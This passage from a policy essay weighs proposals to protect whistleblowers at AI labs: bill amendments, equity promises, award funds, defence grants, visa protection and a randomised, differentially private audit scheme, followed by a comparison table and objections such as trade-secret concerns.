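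Still, this amendment would cover only reports that the act protects. A lab could lawfully pay a departing employee never to criticise it in public, provided the contract clearly exempted reports to managers and government. That was roughly the position under OpenAI's 2024 release.

Gitau and colleagues would therefore also protect disclosure to the public if the person had already reported the problem and nobody had acted within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. The protection would still not cover classified information. Ingrid went to a newspaper about a month after writing to the Attorney General. A court might find that a month was too short a wait, but a model that could help cause thousands of deaths might count as an imminent and serious danger.

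The law would still not cover ordinary criticism. Zoë Hitzig's essay against advertising in ChatGPT describes no substantial and specific danger, and neither does most of what former staff have published about the labs' culture.

The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is another weakness, because it would require a whistleblower to show both that a danger existed and that her employer handled it badly. If Ingrid's lab had held two meetings and added a simple filter, it could argue that it had responded. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase, and I see no good reason to keep it, since the government needs to hear about the danger itself.

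They would also cover breaches of state AI laws, which the bill omits, and people who test a model under a written agreement without being paid by its developer. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), LawAI had advised against protecting reports of danger only when a company had broken its own policies, because a lab with weak policies would then have less to fear from its staff.

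### A promise in the equity agreement

A lab could remove the threat of clawback without waiting for Congress by promising never to make vested equity depend on silence. The Right to Warn signatories asked for this in 2024, and OpenAI conceded much of it in a memo. If Ingrid had seen a 20% chance of losing her units, fully believing such a promise would cut her cost of speaking from $650,000 to $250,000. The promise would cover newspaper essays as well as reports to regulators, so it would be broader than any of the bills.

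The promise would be most reliable if it were written into the equity agreement, with a term that stops the company from changing it without the holder's consent. It should also guarantee former staff the same access to share sales as current staff and rule out forced buyouts. The main limitation is that the promise is voluntary, so the labs most likely to threaten their staff are the least likely to offer it.

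### Awards, legal costs and visas

An office that pays awards to whistleblowers would leave all the financial pressures against speaking up in place and try to outweigh them. The federal bill includes no awards. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress usually offers them only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. An article in the National Law Review argues that an AI whistleblower law should reward complaints as well as permit them. The evidence on awards gives some support to that view, but an office that pays awards out of fines needs laws that impose large fines.

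Gitau and colleagues propose a fine that could fund whistleblower awards, although they do not propose using it that way. They would let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $200 million, and a 10% award from it would be $20 million. Awards funded this way would reward people for suffering retaliation, when the aim is to reward useful information.

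They also suggest that faster vesting could work like a bounty. For example, if Ingrid won her case soon after the lab dismissed her, all 7,200 unvested units could vest at once, giving her $1.44 million without a fine. This too would help only people who had suffered retaliation.

Legal-defence grants pay for defending a lawsuit, a cost that statutes barely reduce. Under the earlier assumptions, being sued would cost Ingrid $550,000 on average now and $415,000 under a better law. A grant covering her $400,000 defence would cut those figures to $150,000 and $15,000.

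AIWI already offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers and introduces them to lawyers, many of whom work for free. But a grant won't encourage people to speak unless they can count on it beforehand. A fund that promised $400,000 to each of 25 people would need $10 million if labs sued all of them, which is small compared with the sums at stake in the industry but large for a non-profit.

Whistleblowers on work visas risk having to leave the country, a loss that money alone cannot make up for. A dismissed worker on an H-1B visa, the most common kind for skilled foreign staff, usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing or not renewing a visa petition because of a protected report should count as retaliation. A worker with credible documents could then stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint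 was pending. She would get this protection early in her case, which is essential because winning after deportation would be of little use. But the proposal would not help someone who resigned to speak, since she would have ended her own sponsorship.

### Reporting with guaranteed deniability

A lab cannot single out a whistleblower and cancel their shares if it doesn't know who they are. Anonymous reporting channels hide the whistleblower's name, but the regulator's response may reveal it. If only three people knew about a failed test and inspectors arrive a week after one of them complained to a manager, the lab can guess who made the report.

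Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, propose making the choice of whom to inspect partly random. Their scheme works as follows:

1. An auditor counts the reports received about each lab since its last audit.
2. The auditor adds random noise to each running total, so that a lab with three reports might show a total of seven, or of minus one.
3. The auditor inspects the lab with the highest noisy total.
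4. That lab's count returns to zero, and the process starts again.

An inspected lab cannot tell whether a report or the noise brought the auditor to its door. The amount of noise sets the strength of the guarantee, which uses a version of differential privacy, a mathematical definition of how little a published result reveals about any one entry in the data. For every possible set A of audit sequences,

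Pr(A with Ingrid's report) ≤ Pr(A without it) + δ

The same holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller δ means better protection.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and the lab thinks there is a 50% chance that Ingrid filed a report. Without seeing the audits, it can guess correctly half the time. After seeing all of them, it can guess correctly at most 55% of the time, because the improvement cannot exceed δ/2. The bound holds even if the lab knows exactly how the scheme works and knows about every other report. If the lab initially thinks there is only a 10% chance that she filed, it would be right 90% of the time by assuming she did not, and the audits can raise that to at most 91%.

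An older method, randomised response, picks a lab to inspect at random with some fixed probability and otherwise picks the one with the most reports. Richter and Kusner proved that this can do only slightly better than choosing at random. With five labs and δ at 0.1, it would pick the most-reported lab at most 30% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, even if that lab had a hundred reports and the others had none.

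Adding noise to the totals works better because a large number of reports can outweigh it. With the same five labs and δ, the noise for a single audit has a standard deviation of about four reports. Under the paper's formula, a lab that led each of the others by ten reports would be chosen for inspection at least 85% of the time. The standard deviation also grows slowly with the number of audits the scheme must cover, reaching about 5.4 reports for twelve audits.

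The scheme does little when a single insider has grave evidence, which is the case that matters most for AI safety. If one of five labs has one report and the others have none, that lab is inspected only about 26% of the time. The rate is low because the scheme guarantees protection for sources, and an auditor who reacted strongly to one report would expose the person who sent it. A regulator would need a separate procedure for emergencies, with weaker protection for the source.

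Repeated reports also weaken the guarantee. If Ingrid filed three, the lab's guess could improve by as much as 15 percentage points. Richter and Kusner tested the scheme only in simulations, and it depends on an auditor who keeps the real counts secret. The scheme cannot protect someone whose file access appears in the lab's logs, or stop inspectors from asking a question so specific that only three people could have prompted it. It would be most useful where many staff might report broad problems, such as a habit of rushing tests.

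### What each proposal would remove

| Proposal | Clawback | Exclusion from tender offers | Severance for silence | Loss of unvested equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill as introduced | Probably forbidden after a protected report | Possibly forbidden after a protected report | Cannot waive the right to report | Remedy after dismissal, but the amount is uncertain |
| Bill with AIWI's amendments | More clearly recoverable | Still not named | Also cannot discourage protected reports | Recoverable, and doubled |
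| Promise in the equity agreement | Removed for all speech | Removed if the promise covers sales | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Award office | Offset for some | Offset for some | Offset for some | Offset for some |
| Deniable reporting | Less likely | Less likely | Unchanged | Less likely |

None of these proposals would have let Jacob Coxon keep the equity he gave up by resigning before his vesting cliff. Nor would they stop former staff from worrying that a warning might lower the value of shares they still own. A lab could reduce the loss from leaving early by vesting equity monthly from the first day, but paying departing staff for work they have not done would defeat the purpose of vesting.

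### Objections to wider protection

OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* favours stronger protection but describes a real trade-off between useful disclosures and employers' legitimate interest in trade secrets. A lab may have spent years on a training method that a competitor could copy from a few pages. But the federal bill protects reports to managers and government, not to competitors, and a warning about a failed test rarely has to reveal the model's design.

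The bill may give labs' trade secrets too much protection. It covers only a "lawful act" of reporting, and the existing immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law. If an employee sent the government test results showing a danger that broke no law, the lab could argue that the employee had acted unlawfully and so had no protection. Congress could close this gap by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

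Some disclosures could help attackers or rival states. A whistleblower might reveal how to get round a model's safeguards, or send sensitive files to a congressional office with poor security. Whistleblower protections should therefore cover only the details that the recipient needs. For example, an employee can tell a newspaper that her lab released a model after it failed a weapons test, without disclosing the questions the model answered.

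Protected reports can also keep technology from rivals, since one of the bill's three categories is security weak enough to allow theft. William Saunders told the Senate about this problem at OpenAI. In a statement published by the Office of Sen. Chris Coons (2025), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called transparency in AI "a public interest and national security imperative".

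A third worry is that protection will attract weak or self-interested reports. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a complaint first, especially if Congress adopted AIWI's proposal to presume retaliation for 90 days. Anthropic employees hold an average of $16 million in unvested stock, so doubling lost equity could make a successful claim there worth $32 million. An employer could rebut the presumption with earlier records of poor work, and the "substantial and specific" requirement should exclude vague complaints. A report made for selfish reasons can still be true. AIWI's Third Opinion service, which lets insiders put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information, could help honest employees find out that a concern is unfounded before they report it.

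Doubling equity is harder to defend. It is partly meant to deter companies, but a large fine paid to the government would do that without giving employees as strong a reason to bring doubtful claims. Returning lost equity once, while still doubling salary, would give Ingrid $4.28 million, or 111% of her loss. She would then need a 90% chance of winning to break even, so Congress would have to choose between more doubtful claims if equity is doubled and fewer honest reports if it is not.

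Employers also need staff to speak candidly to each other. If engineers fear that a colleague will send a half-formed doubt to a regulator, they may stop writing doubts down, and managers may show test results to fewer people. This is a serious drawback and the best reason to protect internal reports as strongly as external ones and to treat going public as a last resort. But an employee who fears losing her shares may also stay silent, even with her manager. LawAI describes whistleblower laws as "minimally burdensome to industry", which seems fair for a bill that requires no tests, licences or delays, though it may understate the effect on trust.

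Lawmakers could let people sell most promises of silence but refuse to enforce any that covers a serious danger, and forbid companies from making vested equity conditional on signing. The argument that well-paid adults should be free to sell their silence has some force for an executive whose own lawyer helps her negotiate a mutual agreement. It has much less for departing OpenAI staff, who had seven days to sign a document that put property they already owned at risk. Even a fair agreement can harm members of the public, who can't negotiate with a lab over a warning they don't know exists.
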